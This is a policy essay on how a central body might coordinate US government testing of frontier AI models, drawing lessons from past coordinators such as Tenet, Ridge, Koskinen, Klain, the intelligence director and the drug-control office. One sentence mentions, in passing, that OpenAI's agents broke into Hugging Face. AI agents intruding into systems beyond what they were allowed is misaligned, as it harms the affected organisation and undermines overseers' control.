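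The duty to publish needs a separate exception for security, because a report that describes an unrepaired weakness helps attackers. Software researchers often give companies 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish. An AI evaluator could do the same and move weapons details to a classified appendix. To prevent the exception from being used to withhold the entire report, an official who delays publication should have to sign a dated explanation. A harder problem is that testing is voluntary in Britain and the United States, so a developer that dislikes the deadline can refuse the test. Publication duties therefore work best where the law also guarantees the evaluator access to models.

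Reporting directly to the legislature works better for secrets, because committees can read classified findings and trade secrets in closed session. The evaluator should send its report to the committees and to its own superiors at the same time, as DOT&E does, so that nobody can edit it on the way. But a majority that supports the president may ignore a warning, and members of the minority can usually do little more than write letters.

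Outside auditors can notice patterns that a committee would miss. They could compare drafts with final reports and check whether unfavourable results took longer to publish. They would mostly need the evaluator's records and a security clearance, so a developer wouldn't have to hand its model to another organisation. But audits are slow. GAO's report on DOT&E came out 13 months after Hegseth ordered the cuts, and several generations of frontier models can appear in that time.

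A record of dissent would let an evaluator who disagrees with a conclusion attach her reasons to the report. American intelligence agencies did this in their October 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons. The classified version included the State Department analysts' objection to the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but the public version left it out. For AI tests, the published summary should therefore at least say that an evaluator disagreed, and about what, even if her reasons have to stay secret.

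Having more than one evaluator would make it harder for a single official to suppress or distort a result. The second team could rerun only a sample of the most important tests, and do so on the developer's own computers to limit the number of copies of the model that a spy could steal. But the NSA and the US center both ultimately answer to the president, so using both gives little protection against interference by him. A British team or one that works for Congress would be more independent, although the reported White House request to keep new models from the British testers suggests that a president can also restrict what an outside evaluator sees.

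## How have coordinators without budget or staff powers fared in other fields?

Coordinators with little formal power have sometimes succeeded, but mostly at short jobs with a clear end. John Koskinen got American agencies to repair their computers before 1 January 2000, and Ron Klain ran the White House response to Ebola for four months in 2014 and 2015. Three others struggled in open-ended jobs: the head of American intelligence before 2004, Tom Ridge at the White House after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the European Union's first counter-terrorism coordinator. The comparison is imperfect, because the intelligence chief had some powers that he barely used against al-Qaeda, and Koskinen could rely on the government's budget office to use its powers on his behalf.

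### An intelligence chief declares war

Under the National Security Act of 1947, the Director of Central Intelligence ran the CIA and coordinated the other intelligence agencies. By the late 1990s there were more than a dozen agencies, and OODA Loop (2004) puts their combined budget at $30 billion. About 80% of the money went to agencies in the Defense Department, such as the NSA, whose heads answered to the defense secretary.

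Congress had given the director weak versions of several external powers. He drew up the joint budget request for national intelligence. He could move money between agencies if OMB agreed, and he could move staff for up to a year, but the secretary in charge of an affected agency could block either move. The defense secretary had to seek the director's agreement before recommending a new head of the NSA, but could make the recommendation without it.

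On 4 December 1998, four months after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, tried to mobilise all the intelligence agencies. "We are at war," he wrote in a memo, adding that he wanted no people or resources spared. The memo had little overall effect, according to the 9/11 Commission's staff paper *The Performance of the Intelligence Community*. Tenet addressed it only to several CIA officials and his deputy for managing the other agencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘A Fundamental Uncertainty’*, which reprints part of the paper.

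In December 1998, George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, wrote in a memo about Bin Ladin that "we are at war" and that he wanted no resources or people spared, either at the CIA or in the other intelligence agencies. According to the 9/11 Commission's final report, Joan Dempsey, his deputy for community management, sent the memo to the heads of the main agencies, but few people below them saw it. The NSA's director thought it applied only to the CIA, because nobody had told him that the NSA was falling short. CIA officials thought they were already doing all they could and that Tenet meant the other agencies. The report lists management among four kinds of failure that the attacks revealed.

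The memo is poor evidence that a coordinator needs power over budgets, though it is often used that way, because it also changed little inside the CIA, where Tenet controlled the money and the senior appointments. An order without specific tasks and deadlines would probably fail under any budget law. Some of his staff also lacked time. The Los Angeles Times' *9/11 Panel Finds CIA Slow to See Looming Threat From Al Qaeda* reports that CIA analysts were too overworked to write more thorough studies.

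Tenet rejected much of this criticism. In the CIA's *Response to Inspector General's 9/11 Accountability Final Draft Report*, he argued that his head of collection had, at his direction, been pressing several agencies for more intelligence on al-Qaeda since early 1998. In another part of his defence, published by the declassified-documents website The Black Vault, he said that the president set the national priorities and that he himself had shifted resources through the budget process as far as he could. He was defending himself against findings of personal blame, but his point about priorities is fair, because a 1995 presidential directive told the agencies to cover many other subjects and he couldn't cancel it.

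The inspector general found that Tenet had used his transfer power several times in the five years before the attacks to move money from other agencies to the CIA. None of it went to programmes aimed at Osama bin Laden or al-Qaeda. The defense secretary's right to object may have discouraged larger transfers, but Tenet evidently could move some money when he wanted to.

The 9/11 Commission nevertheless blamed the design of the post. It concluded that the director was responsible for all the agencies' performance but could not control their budgets, hire or fire their senior managers, or set common standards for staff and information systems. Congress abolished the post in December 2004 and created a stronger one.

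### Tom Ridge and the homeland

President George W. Bush announced the Office of Homeland Security nine days after the September 11 attacks and chose Tom Ridge, the governor of Pennsylvania, to lead it. Ridge had cabinet rank and an office in the West Wing. His task was to coordinate more than 40 agencies and write a national strategy against terrorism at home.

*Executive Order 13228* (Bush, 2001) let Ridge advise agencies on their budget requests and required him to certify to OMB's director the funding he thought necessary before the president's budget went to Congress. But it did not say what would happen if OMB chose a lower figure. The order allowed agencies to lend him staff, with the approval of the White House chief of staff, but did not require them to. It also left every agency's existing authority unchanged.

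Ridge does not appear to have tried to change agencies' homeland-security budgets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2004), so his certification power was never really tested. He may not have needed to change them at first, because Bush's request for 2003 roughly doubled homeland-security spending, from $19.5 billion to $37.7 billion, and few agencies had to give anything up.

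He ran into difficulty when he asked agencies to give up authority. In December 2001 his aides proposed a single agency for border security, and five cabinet departments were among those opposed. His office expected to have 186 staff, 170 of them on loan from other agencies, so most of the people designing such mergers would eventually return to agencies that might lose from them.

Other departments also left Ridge out. The Pentagon suspended air patrols over New York without consulting him, and an aide to the defense secretary explained, "We don't tell the Office of Homeland Security about recommendations, only about decisions." The attorney general announced a possible threat to banks on his own. Although Ridge worked a few steps from the Oval Office, he did not attend the fuller of the president's two daily intelligence briefings.

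Ridge was more successful with small requests. He kept a Coast Guard cutter in New York harbour when the state's governor asked for it, and found money for the Postal Service to buy machines that could kill anthrax in the mail. In March 2002, a presidential directive established his colour-coded system of terrorism warnings, despite earlier resistance.

He also lost a possible ally in Congress, which might otherwise have pressed the departments to cooperate with him. The White House would not let him testify formally because he was a presidential adviser, and the chairman of a House subcommittee responded by threatening the White House's own funding.

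In April 2002, Ridge and three other White House officials began secretly drafting a plan for a Department of Homeland Security. Bush's *Executive Order 13267* put the office that planned the transition inside OMB. Ridge became the department's first secretary in January 2003 and commanded the agencies that moved into it. His old office had disappeared from the president's budget by the 2005 request.

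The Congressional Research Service compares Ridge with James Byrnes, who coordinated the American economy during the Second World War. Byrnes led the Office of War Mobilization from 1943 with a small staff. Unlike Ridge, he could issue directives that agencies were obliged to carry out, a power he held under an order from President Roosevelt, who also supported him openly. Herman Somers, a political scientist who had worked in the office for 16 months, later judged it a success. Somers had reason to favor his former office, and officials are more willing to obey during a world war, but the case still shows that a power to give orders can partly substitute for a power over budgets.

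One of the rules Somers drew from the experience was that a coordinator should not run operations, because its office would then become another agency competing with the rest. The US center breaks this rule by design, since it both tests models and convenes other testers. The NSA may be less willing to lend cyber specialists to an office that does similar work itself.

### Europe's counter-terrorism coordinator

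After bombs killed more than 190 people in Madrid in March 2004, EU leaders created the post of Counter-Terrorism Coordinator and gave it to Gijs de Vries, a former Dutch minister. His mandate, quoted in the House of Lords European Union Committee's *After Madrid* (2005), was to coordinate the work of the Council, where the member states' governments meet, keep an overview of the EU's measures against terrorism, and follow up the Council's decisions. He apparently had no more detailed job description. Several witnesses mainly told the committee what he should not do, such as coordinate police operations.

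Keohane (2005) points out in *The EU and counter-terrorism* that de Vries, the EU's counter-terrorism coordinator, had no budget, could not propose laws and could not chair meetings of ministers. He audited a list of more than 150 promised measures and tried to persuade governments to carry them out. Italy adopted the common arrest warrant only in April 2005, more than three years after governments had agreed on it. An unnamed senior EU official told Keohane that only ten of the 25 governments took de Vries seriously. European Commission officials distrusted him because he worked for the governments.

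Keohane credits de Vries with pushing the EU towards new laws on terrorist funding and with persuading the six Gulf states to do more about it. But de Vries complained repeatedly about how slowly the EU made decisions. In November 2006 he warned that ministers' lack of resolve could damage trust in the EU (Agence Europe's *Member States imperil EU's credibility, says Gijs de Vries* (2006)). In a farewell interview with Le Monde, he called for a review of how the Council makes decisions (Stroobants (2007), in *Gijs de Vries*).

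The EU's counter-terrorism coordinator left in March 2007, and governments took about six months to replace him. One official said his departure "didn't really upset anyone much", according to Kubosova's *EU geen haast benoeming nieuwe anti-terrorisme coördinator*. Others admitted that the post had too few powers and existed mainly for the media.

The second coordinator, Gilles de Kerchove, had no more formal power than the first but held the post for 14 years. Bellinger and Propp (2021), in *A Belated Farewell to (and a Liber Amicorum Honoring) Former EU Counterterrorism*, say that he turned it into the "cockpit" of EU counter-terrorism, but they were friends of his writing a retirement tribute. In a debate during his tenure, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *EUC Report* (2012), a member of the House of Lords found the role extremely difficult to justify.

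In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, de Kerchove stresses his early warning about Europeans going to fight in Syria, which he says he was probably the first to raise within the EU, in 2013. His role grew after the Islamic State attacks on Paris and Brussels in 2015 and 2016, when governments wanted the EU to do more. The attacks created the opportunity for a larger role, and his skill and contacts may have helped him use it.

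Even then, governments could ignore de Kerchove. He estimated that about 5,000 Europeans had gone to join the Islamic State, but in 2016 the EU police agency's database held only around 3,000 cases. Five countries had supplied more than 90% of the entries. He criticised the governments publicly but could not make them share more.

De Vries, in *EU Counterterrorism Policy 2005-2020*, attributes the EU's mixed record to its powers in each field. The EU made progress where it could legislate or spend, and where governments could decide by majority. Intelligence mostly remained outside its powers. Before December 2009, the Commission could not take a government to court for ignoring agreed police measures. After it gained that power, resistance weakened, but compliance was still patchy, and the Commission had to start proceedings against all 28 member states over one law on money laundering.

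But de Vries also describes a method that needed no such power. In September 2001 governments agreed to review each other's arrangements against terrorism, although the work did not really start until 2003. The main recommendation of a 2004 interim report was that each government should set up a national coordinating body. Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and several others did so in 2004 and 2005. Finland held back at first but later made the changes. Officials may accept criticism more readily from colleagues who face the same review. A central AI body could organise similar reviews of how agencies test models, though an agency that did badly would face only embarrassment.

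The EU still has a counter-terrorism coordinator, the fourth since 2004, according to the Council of the EU's *Counter-Terrorism Coordinator*, so the post counts as a failure only if judged by its first few years. It is also better evidence about coordination between governments than within one, since nobody can order France to share its intelligence, whereas a president can give orders to the NSA.

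### The year-2000 repairs

Many older computers stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. In February 1998 President Clinton created a council to get federal agencies to fix the problem. Its chairman, John Koskinen, had a small staff and could not change an agency's budget or dismiss its employees.

Koskinen's mandate was still stronger than Ridge's. *Executive Order 13073* (Clinton, 1998) required agency heads to give the repairs "the highest priority attention" and to provide information and staff when he asked, as far as the law allowed. Each department had to send him a representative senior enough to commit its resources. He and the director of OMB reported to the president on agencies' progress at least every quarter, so an agency that fell behind could expect the people who reviewed its budget to know.

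OMB had already used such information in 1997, when it told several agencies with poor progress that it would presume against funding their new computer projects unless the projects helped with the repairs. Koskinen had recently been OMB's deputy director for management, and his vice chair, Sally Katzen, had also worked there, according to Washington Technology's *Year 2000 Council Gets Thumbs-Up from Industry* (1998). They therefore knew how to get OMB's help and whom to ask.

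Congress added $3.35 billion in emergency money in October 1998, and OMB decided how to divide most of the civilian share. Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee, gave agencies public letter grades, so a slow department faced embarrassment as well as a loss of funds.

Agencies reported that about 35% of their most important systems were ready when Koskinen started, and 99.9% by December 1999. By then, Clinton's *Executive Order 13127* (1999) had given him a centre to collect reports of failures. The centre worked around the clock over the new year and stayed open to watch for problems on 29 February, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). Few serious failures occurred, although the Pentagon lost the use of some spy-satellite images for several hours. The council closed that spring.

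Route Fifty's *Former Y2K czar John Koskinen takes post in D.C. government* (2000) reports that many observers credited Koskinen with helping to prevent a national crisis. That is harder to establish than the repairs themselves, because countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. The danger may have been smaller than people feared. Agencies also had a strong reason to make the repairs without a coordinator, because their own payments and records would otherwise have failed. Koskinen's clearest contribution was probably spotting the agencies that were falling behind while they still had time to catch up.

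### Klain and Ebola

By October 2014, Ebola had killed more than 4,000 people in West Africa, and two nurses in Dallas had caught it from a patient. President Obama appointed Ron Klain to coordinate the government's response. Klain was a lawyer with no medical training, but he had been chief of staff to two vice presidents and had overseen spending under the 2009 economic stimulus. He reported to the president's national security and homeland security advisers. His authority came from the president's appointment rather than a statute, and he had no budget of his own.

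The White House asked Congress for $6.2 billion in emergency money two weeks after Klain started, and Congress provided about $5.4 billion in December. By early December the number of American hospitals ready to treat Ebola patients had risen from three to 35, and the number of laboratories able to test for the virus from 13 to 42. Nobody caught the disease inside the United States after Klain took the job, and he left in February 2015.

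He can't take all the credit. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had begun to tighten its advice to hospitals before he arrived, and Ebola does not spread easily where hospitals have enough protective equipment. Local people, aid organisations and several governments working in West Africa brought about most of the fall in deaths. The American effort there was also slow to adjust. The New York Times reported in 2015 that 11 treatment centres built by the US military in Liberia had treated a total of only 28 Ebola patients, because the epidemic had declined before most opened.

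Some state and federal officials also departed from White House policy. Two days after Klain started, the governors of New York and New Jersey went beyond federal advice by quarantining returning health workers. Days later, the defense secretary ordered 21 days of isolation for all troops returning from the region, a stricter rule than the one for civilians. Obama defended the difference, but it shows that even during an emergency a department could set its own policy when it thought its people were at risk.

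### Power on loan from the president

The press calls officials like Ridge, Koskinen and Klain "czars", a name that exaggerates their power. In *Czars in the White House* (2015), the political scientists Justin Vaughn and José Villalobos treat them as a management tool for presidents who face problems that cross departments. In *The President's Czars* (2012), Mitchel Sollenberger and Mark Rozell object that such officials can escape Congress's control. They reserve the word "czar" for people who make final decisions without Senate confirmation, which describes Byrnes in 1943 much better than Ridge. But Ridge's refusal to testify formally illustrates their concern well.

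Two people served in turn as President Nixon's energy coordinator in 1973, which allows an unusually close comparison. The first, John Love, resigned after about five months and complained that he had struggled to get the president's attention. His successor, William Simon, was much more effective. Simon had Nixon's public support and led a new Federal Energy Office, which had its own staff and soon had legal authority to allocate fuel. However, the Arab oil embargo had also begun shortly before his appointment, so the comparison can't show whether the embargo, Nixon's support or the formal powers mattered most.

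A coordinator can also appeal to the president only so often. Koskinen and Klain could do so occasionally because each had a single urgent problem that was already in the news. A coordinator of AI testing might need an agency's help with every major model. If the center asked the president every month to settle a staffing dispute over two chemists, he would soon stop responding.

### Agreements between technical agencies

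Some agencies cooperate for years on technical work without a czar. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, Harvard Law Review, 2012) describes duties to consult that range from optional advice, to a requirement to answer another agency's comments publicly, to a rule that one agency can't act until another agrees. Agencies can also sign agreements with each other or write rules jointly. Most of these methods don't change any agency's budget.

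Their leading example is closer to AI testing than Ebola is. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pollution from cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates their fuel economy. In 2010 the two agencies issued joint standards so that carmakers would not face conflicting rules. Their engineers shared data and analysis, and the agencies issued a second set of standards in 2012. Both agencies had legal duties they had to meet anyway, and the White House wanted an agreement. Freeman had worked on the policy there, so she was not a neutral judge of its success.

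The cooperation ended under the next administration. In 2018 the highway agency led the analysis behind a proposal to weaken the standards, using its own model. EPA engineers objected to the results, and one official asked the highway agency to remove the EPA's name and logo from the analysis. The laws giving both agencies authority over cars had not changed, but the White House now wanted a different answer. An agreement between AI testers could also last for years and then break down over a politically important result.

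The stronger forms of consultation that Freeman and Rossi describe resemble the legal duty to listen discussed earlier, and might help the US center more than another agreement would. A court or committee could later ask to see an agency's written reply. But a duty to respond does not give the center expert staff, such as weapons scientists. It works best when the center already has a finding and needs an official to take it seriously.

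### Reputation takes time

*The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, offers the best-developed explanation of how an agency can gain influence before it has formal power. It compares three American departments between 1862 and 1928. Officials at the Post Office and the Agriculture Department won new programmes and considerable freedom to run them, while those at the Interior Department mostly did not.

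Carpenter argues that officials who stayed in their posts for years developed skills that no other organisation had, and used them to solve visible problems such as mail fraud and adulterated food. They also built ties with many groups, including farmers, scientists, businesses and women's organisations. In his account, refusing these officials eventually became politically damaging for both parties, and Congress often gave them legal powers only after they had earned this support.

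This helps explain UK AISI's influence. Its testers have found flaws that developers value knowing about, and ministers, the security agencies and the public have all heard of its work. But the theory also gives reasons to doubt that the US center can soon gain influence the same way. It had three heads between April and July 2026, and it can no longer publish the results that would show outsiders how good its testers are. Developers may learn how good they are from private reports, but members of Congress and scientists outside government mostly can't.

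Carpenter's successful officials also had their own staff and programmes, so his cases don't show that reputation can replace internal powers. Reputation could more plausibly replace external powers, but it can also discourage other agencies from cooperating. The NSA, for example, has its own reputation for cyber expertise to protect, and it gains little if its specialists find a serious flaw and the center gets the credit.

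### How much of this applies to AI testing

The table compares the conditions that helped Koskinen and Klain with those of routine AI testing in the United States.

| Condition | Koskinen or Klain | Routine AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Koskinen had a date that nobody could move | Each release sets a date, but the developer can change it |
| Length | About two years for Koskinen and four months for Klain | As long as developers release new models |
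| New money | $3.35 billion and about $5.4 billion | An undecided request for $27 million |
| Agencies' own interest | Agencies needed their own computers to work | A lender loses a specialist and may gain little |
| Measure of progress | Repaired systems, equipped hospitals | No agreed count of dangers found or missed |
| Appeals to the president | Occasional, on a subject already in the news | Frequent, often on secret and technical subjects |

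In AI testing, the closest parallel to the year-2000 deadline is a model's release date. A developer that offers a model 30 days before release gives testers a reason to act quickly, and an agency might lend someone for a month more readily than for a year. But an agency that ignored the year-2000 problem would have had trouble paying its own staff in January, whereas if the Energy Department declines to help test a chatbot, the release usually goes ahead and the department's laboratories carry on as before.

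The budget office's help is easier to copy. The president could order the center and OMB to report jointly every quarter on which agencies had provided specialists, computers and test data for AI evaluations. The center would gain no power over other agencies' money, but budget officials could see which agencies had refused and ask about it when those agencies next wanted an increase. This would work only if OMB officials cared enough to ask, as they did before 2000, when they faced a known date.

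Some AI work is like the Ebola response. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the government could have used one person with access to the president to spend a few weeks deciding which agency did what. The Super Intelligence Force's 120-day report is another short task with a clear end. Success at either would be little evidence that agencies would still be lending experts for tests three years later.

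Temporary coordination can be hard to sustain, as American pandemic policy shows. After the Ebola epidemic, Klain argued for a permanent pandemic office in the White House, and Obama's National Security Council had one by 2016. In 2018, under President Trump, the council merged the office into a larger unit when the office's head left. A former council official has argued that the merger kept the expertise and removed duplication, while the office's first leader thought the merger slowed the response to Covid-19. In January 2020 the White House formed a new task force and a month later appointed another coordinator.

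## What changed where coordinators were given such powers?

Coordinators given legal power over other agencies' budgets or staff careers changed what those agencies did, but by less than the wording of the laws suggests. In 1997 the White House drug-policy office refused to approve the Pentagon's drug budget and won about half the increase it wanted. A 1986 law required officers to work outside their own service before becoming a general or admiral, and good officers began to want those posts. A British digital unit could block other departments' technology projects, and it reported large savings while a powerful minister backed it. The US Director of National Intelligence has the widest powers of these coordinators but the least certain results.

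### What Congress gave the intelligence director

Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in December 2004. The previous intelligence director had only drafted a joint budget request. Under *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, the new director "determines" a single budget for national intelligence, which covers the CIA and much of the work of agencies such as the NSA. The defense secretary can attach comments when the budget is sent to the president but can't rewrite it. Once Congress appropriates the money, the Office of Management and Budget releases it at the director's "exclusive direction". The money still passes through the departments' own accountants, and if an accountant defies the director, the director has 15 days to tell the president and Congress.

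He can also move money between agencies during the year, with OMB's approval, if it goes to something more important. If the department losing the money doesn't consent, he can take only less than $150 million and less than 5% of its intelligence money in any year. The limit is $100 million for an agency with $2 billion, and $150 million for any agency with more than $3 billion. He can't use a transfer to end the purchase of a major system unless the department agrees. This was a real gain, because the old director could move nothing over a secretary's objection, but $150 million was only about 0.3% of the $53.1 billion that national intelligence received in 2010.

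His power over staff has similar limits. He can move up to 100 people to a new intelligence center in its first year, and others between agencies for up to two years. OMB has to approve, and the longer moves have to follow procedures he develops with the department heads, so a reluctant department has many chances to delay them. He can also make service in more than one agency a condition of promotion to senior posts, an idea Congress borrowed from the armed forces. The defense secretary needs the director's agreement to recommend a new head of the NSA to the president, although the two can take a disagreement to the president.

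The most contested part of the 2004 act was a clause protecting the departments. Duncan Hunter, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, held up the bill because he feared it would come between military commanders and their intelligence. The compromise required the president to issue guidelines that respected and did not "abrogate" the legal responsibilities of department heads. In 2008 President Bush's Executive Order 13470 told agencies to carry out the director's instructions, but let a department head who thought an instruction infringed those responsibilities appeal to the National Security Council or the president. A secretary on good terms with the president could therefore contest almost anything important.

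### Blair, Panetta and the station chiefs

The budget was little help to Dennis Blair, the third director, in such a contest. In May 2009 he issued a directive claiming the right to choose his own representative in each foreign capital. He would usually pick the CIA's station chief, but might choose someone from another agency where, for example, eavesdropping mattered more than human spies. Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, told his staff to disregard the directive.

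By law Panetta reported to Blair, who also determined the CIA's budget, but the dispute still went to the White House. After months, in November, the White House sided with the CIA. Blair resigned the following May, after other disagreements and a Senate report on the failure to prevent the attempted bombing of an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009.

Control over a budget is poorly suited to settling a dispute about one appointment. Blair could in theory have punished the CIA by cutting its next budget, but doing so during two wars would have hurt the country's intelligence work, and Panetta had influence with the president.

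The director's powers have worked better on large purchases. John Negroponte, the first director, reportedly ended part of a troubled spy-satellite programme in 2005, and his successor, Mike McConnell, cancelled another satellite in 2007. The old director would have found both decisions harder, because most of the satellite money was in the defence budget. James Clapper, the fourth director, persuaded the defence secretary in 2010 to support moving national intelligence money out of the defence budget, but Congress refused.

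Assessments of the office have been mixed. In 2008 its inspector general found that many intelligence employees, including senior ones, could not clearly explain what the office was for. The Senate's report on the Detroit plot listed 14 failures, several of them at the National Counterterrorism Center, which the 2004 act had put under the director to piece together intelligence about such threats. The agencies had shared more information than before September 2001, but analysts still failed to connect it. GAO audited the programme of postings between agencies in 2012 and found no overall strategy and no good measures of its results. No one has produced a convincing estimate of how many attacks or intelligence failures the reform prevented.

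### An office that others could empty

The director's office had about 2,000 staff when President Trump returned to office in 2025. By July 2026 it had little more than half as many, according to congressional aides cited in The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, had announced a 40% cut in August 2025 and said it would save more than $700 million a year (TRT World's *Gabbard mass culls US intel office workforce by 40%*). After she left, Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official with no background in national security, became acting director in June 2026 and continued the cuts.

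Much of the office's workforce was on loan from the CIA and other agencies, which made it easy to shrink. Pulte first dismissed six people and sent 45 back to their home agencies (CBS News, *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*). A senior official was placed on leave that month as more staff on loan apparently went home (DiMolfetta 2026, *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*). The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, lost about 20 people, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. On 28 July, hours before the Senate voted on Jay Clayton's appointment, Pulte announced a 30% staff reduction and a fifth, "near final" round of dismissals (DiMolfetta 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*).

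Supporters of the cuts have a reasonable argument. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, thinks the office had grown far beyond its purpose and has proposed a cap of 650 full-time employees, according to MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs*. The senior Democrats on both intelligence committees accepted that some staff could be cut, but objected to an acting head making large reductions. A coordinator can allocate a budget with fewer than 2,000 people, but it needs enough staff who understand the agencies' programmes to know which figures to challenge, and it isn't clear how many of those remain.

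Cotton's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), also proposed to repeal the director's powers to transfer staff and to require service in several agencies for promotion. It would move the national counterintelligence center to the FBI. But it left the director's control of the consolidated budget almost unchanged. Critics of the office were evidently more willing to remove its influence over careers than its influence over money, perhaps because someone has to compile the intelligence budget in any case.

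The law gives Clayton a large say over intelligence spending, but he now has far fewer staff to help him use it. For a central AI evaluation body, the cuts show the risk of relying on secondees, because a superior who is hostile or just wants to save money can send them home without dismissing many people.

### The drug office says no to the Pentagon

The Office of National Drug Control Policy is the closest existing model for an AI testing body with the power to certify agencies' budgets. Congress created it in 1988 to write a national drug strategy and check that agencies asked for enough money to carry it out. GAO's *Drug Control* (1999) describes the process step by step, using the fiscal 1999 budgets of four agencies.

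The drug office told departments its priorities in the early summer of 1997. It then read their draft budgets and sent letters naming the programmes that needed more money. Departments submitted revised figures in the autumn, and the office either certified them or recommended changes that would make them adequate. The law required department heads to make those changes before sending their budgets to OMB. The office issued 14 decisions that year, covering about 93% of the drug budget, and refused certification only to the Defense Department.

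The Pentagon's draft budget included $809 million for drug control. Barry McCaffrey, a retired general who led the drug office, wanted another $141 million, more than half of it to reduce coca growing in the Andes. Defense Secretary William Cohen replied that the sums were excessive and that he lacked legal authority for some of the Andean work. On 6 November McCaffrey refused to certify the budget, then wrote to senior officials and members of Congress. Government Executive's *DoD, Drug Czar in Budget Spat* (1997) called the criticism unprecedented. The Los Angeles Times article *Drug Czar Attacks Pentagon's Effort in Fight* quoted an unnamed member of McCaffrey's staff as saying that the office was "doing this to make a point".

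Cohen didn't comply, although the law required him to. McCaffrey had to appeal to OMB and the president, and in December the Pentagon agreed to raise its figure by $74 million, to $883 million. That was just over half the increase McCaffrey had asked for. Congress later provided $937 million, nearly the full amount he had sought. Some of this might have happened anyway, since the Pentagon had said in September that its figures were preliminary and could rise.

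A quieter dispute that autumn gives better evidence. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), which funds drug treatment, had left most of what McCaffrey's office wanted out of its budget. The office drafted a letter refusing to certify it. After two meetings, SAMHSA's parent department added about $192 million for drug programmes to a budget it had already sent to OMB, a step officials described as unusual. The office certified the new figure about a week later. The timing makes it hard to attribute the increase to anything except the threat to refuse certification.

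But OMB and the president then cut most of the gain. The table gives GAO's figures for all four agencies, in millions of dollars.

| Agency | 1998 budget | Autumn request for 1999 | President's request | Congress's final amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Enforcement Administration | 1,200 | 1,309 | 1,255 | 1,299 |
| Customs Service | 606 | 773 | 673 | 956 |
| SAMHSA | 1,320 | 1,438, raised to 1,630 | 1,360 | 1,481 |
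| Defense Department | 848 | 809 (refused) | 883 | 937 |

SAMHSA's final request was $270 million below the figure the drug office had certified. OMB cut $100 million from Customs' request even though the office had certified that too. GAO concluded that certification had not increased the president's request for three of the four agencies. The largest late increases came from an emergency act of Congress. McCaffrey opposed a related law as an attempt to micromanage his strategy.

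So certification influenced the agencies more than it influenced OMB. A coordinator can use it to declare a budget too small, but it does little to stop an agency from spending ample money badly.

A smaller arrangement may have been more useful. OMB set aside $100 million for drug agencies in that year's budget and divided it on the drug office's advice. Customs received $25 million of it for border-inspection equipment. Agencies had a reason to cooperate with an office that could add to their budgets, and none had to lose money first.

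### Powers left in the drawer

By 1999 the drug office had never used its two strongest powers. It could transfer up to 3% of an agency's drug money to another agency, but only if both agreed. It could also issue notices directing how agencies spent money they already had. Its officials told GAO that having the power to issue notices made their requests more persuasive, but that they preferred to negotiate because using either power could damage relationships they needed the following year. They couldn't remember rejecting any agency's proposal to redirect its own drug funds.

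The Pentagon refusal was still the only one in the drug office's history when GAO checked again in *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2011). Drug office officials described the threat of refusal as valuable leverage. At least four of the six agencies GAO questioned found the budget process somewhat or very effective at tasks such as setting priorities. But five of the six said the drug office's guidance was not the only influence on their priorities, mostly because OMB or their own department had the final say. Some added that the guidance arrived too late to affect their first budget drafts.

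The office refused certification only once in more than twenty years. Agencies may have given in early to avoid a refusal, as SAMHSA did, or the office may have come to certify whatever it received. In 1997 it certified three agencies without seeing their complete budgets, one of them on figures it called only "minimally" adequate. Each explanation is probably true of some agencies, but the number of refusals doesn't show which ones.

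The office's record on drugs is poor, but its budget powers aren't the main reason. Its 2010 strategy aimed to cut drug deaths by 15% in five years. Sacco and Finklea (2013), in *Reauthorizing the Office of National Drug Control Policy*, cite GAO's finding that the government had made no progress on most of the strategy's goals, even though agencies were on track to complete most of the actions it listed. Agencies were largely carrying out the strategy, but drug use didn't respond as hoped, and any coordinator could face the same gap between compliance and results. Overdose deaths later passed 100,000 a year before falling to about 80,000 in 2024, according to GAO. Fentanyl and the overprescription of painkillers explain far more of this than the quality of budget reviews does.

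Other failures were the office's own. In 1993 GAO found that frequent conflict had strained the office's relations with at least three departments. The office produced no national strategy in 2017 or 2018, although the law required one, and its 2019 and 2020 strategies fell short of the legal requirements (*Drug Misuse*, a GAO summary). In a later audit, *Drug Control*, GAO checked the 2022 strategy against selected requirements and found that it met only some of them. Strong legal powers over other agencies' budgets did not ensure that the office wrote the plan those budgets were supposed to fund.

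### How the Pentagon made joint work a route to promotion

In the early 1980s, each of the American armed services kept its best officers for itself, a problem AI taskforces would recognise. Joint posts, in which officers worked on a staff drawn from all the services, hurt their careers because their own service's boards decided promotions. A Senate staff study in 1985 found that officers in these posts often had little preparation, left too soon and felt pressure to protect their own service's interests.

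The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 changed the incentives by normally requiring officers to complete a joint posting, usually of about three years, before promotion to general or admiral. The services also had to promote officers on the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military leaders, at least as often as officers on their own headquarters staffs. This rule stopped services from sending weak officers to joint posts and then passing them over. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs could review promotion lists, and the defense secretary could send back a list that treated joint officers badly.

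These rules gave coordinators none of the services' money, but commanders didn't have to win an argument over every loan of staff. Ambitious majors asked for joint postings because they wanted to become generals.

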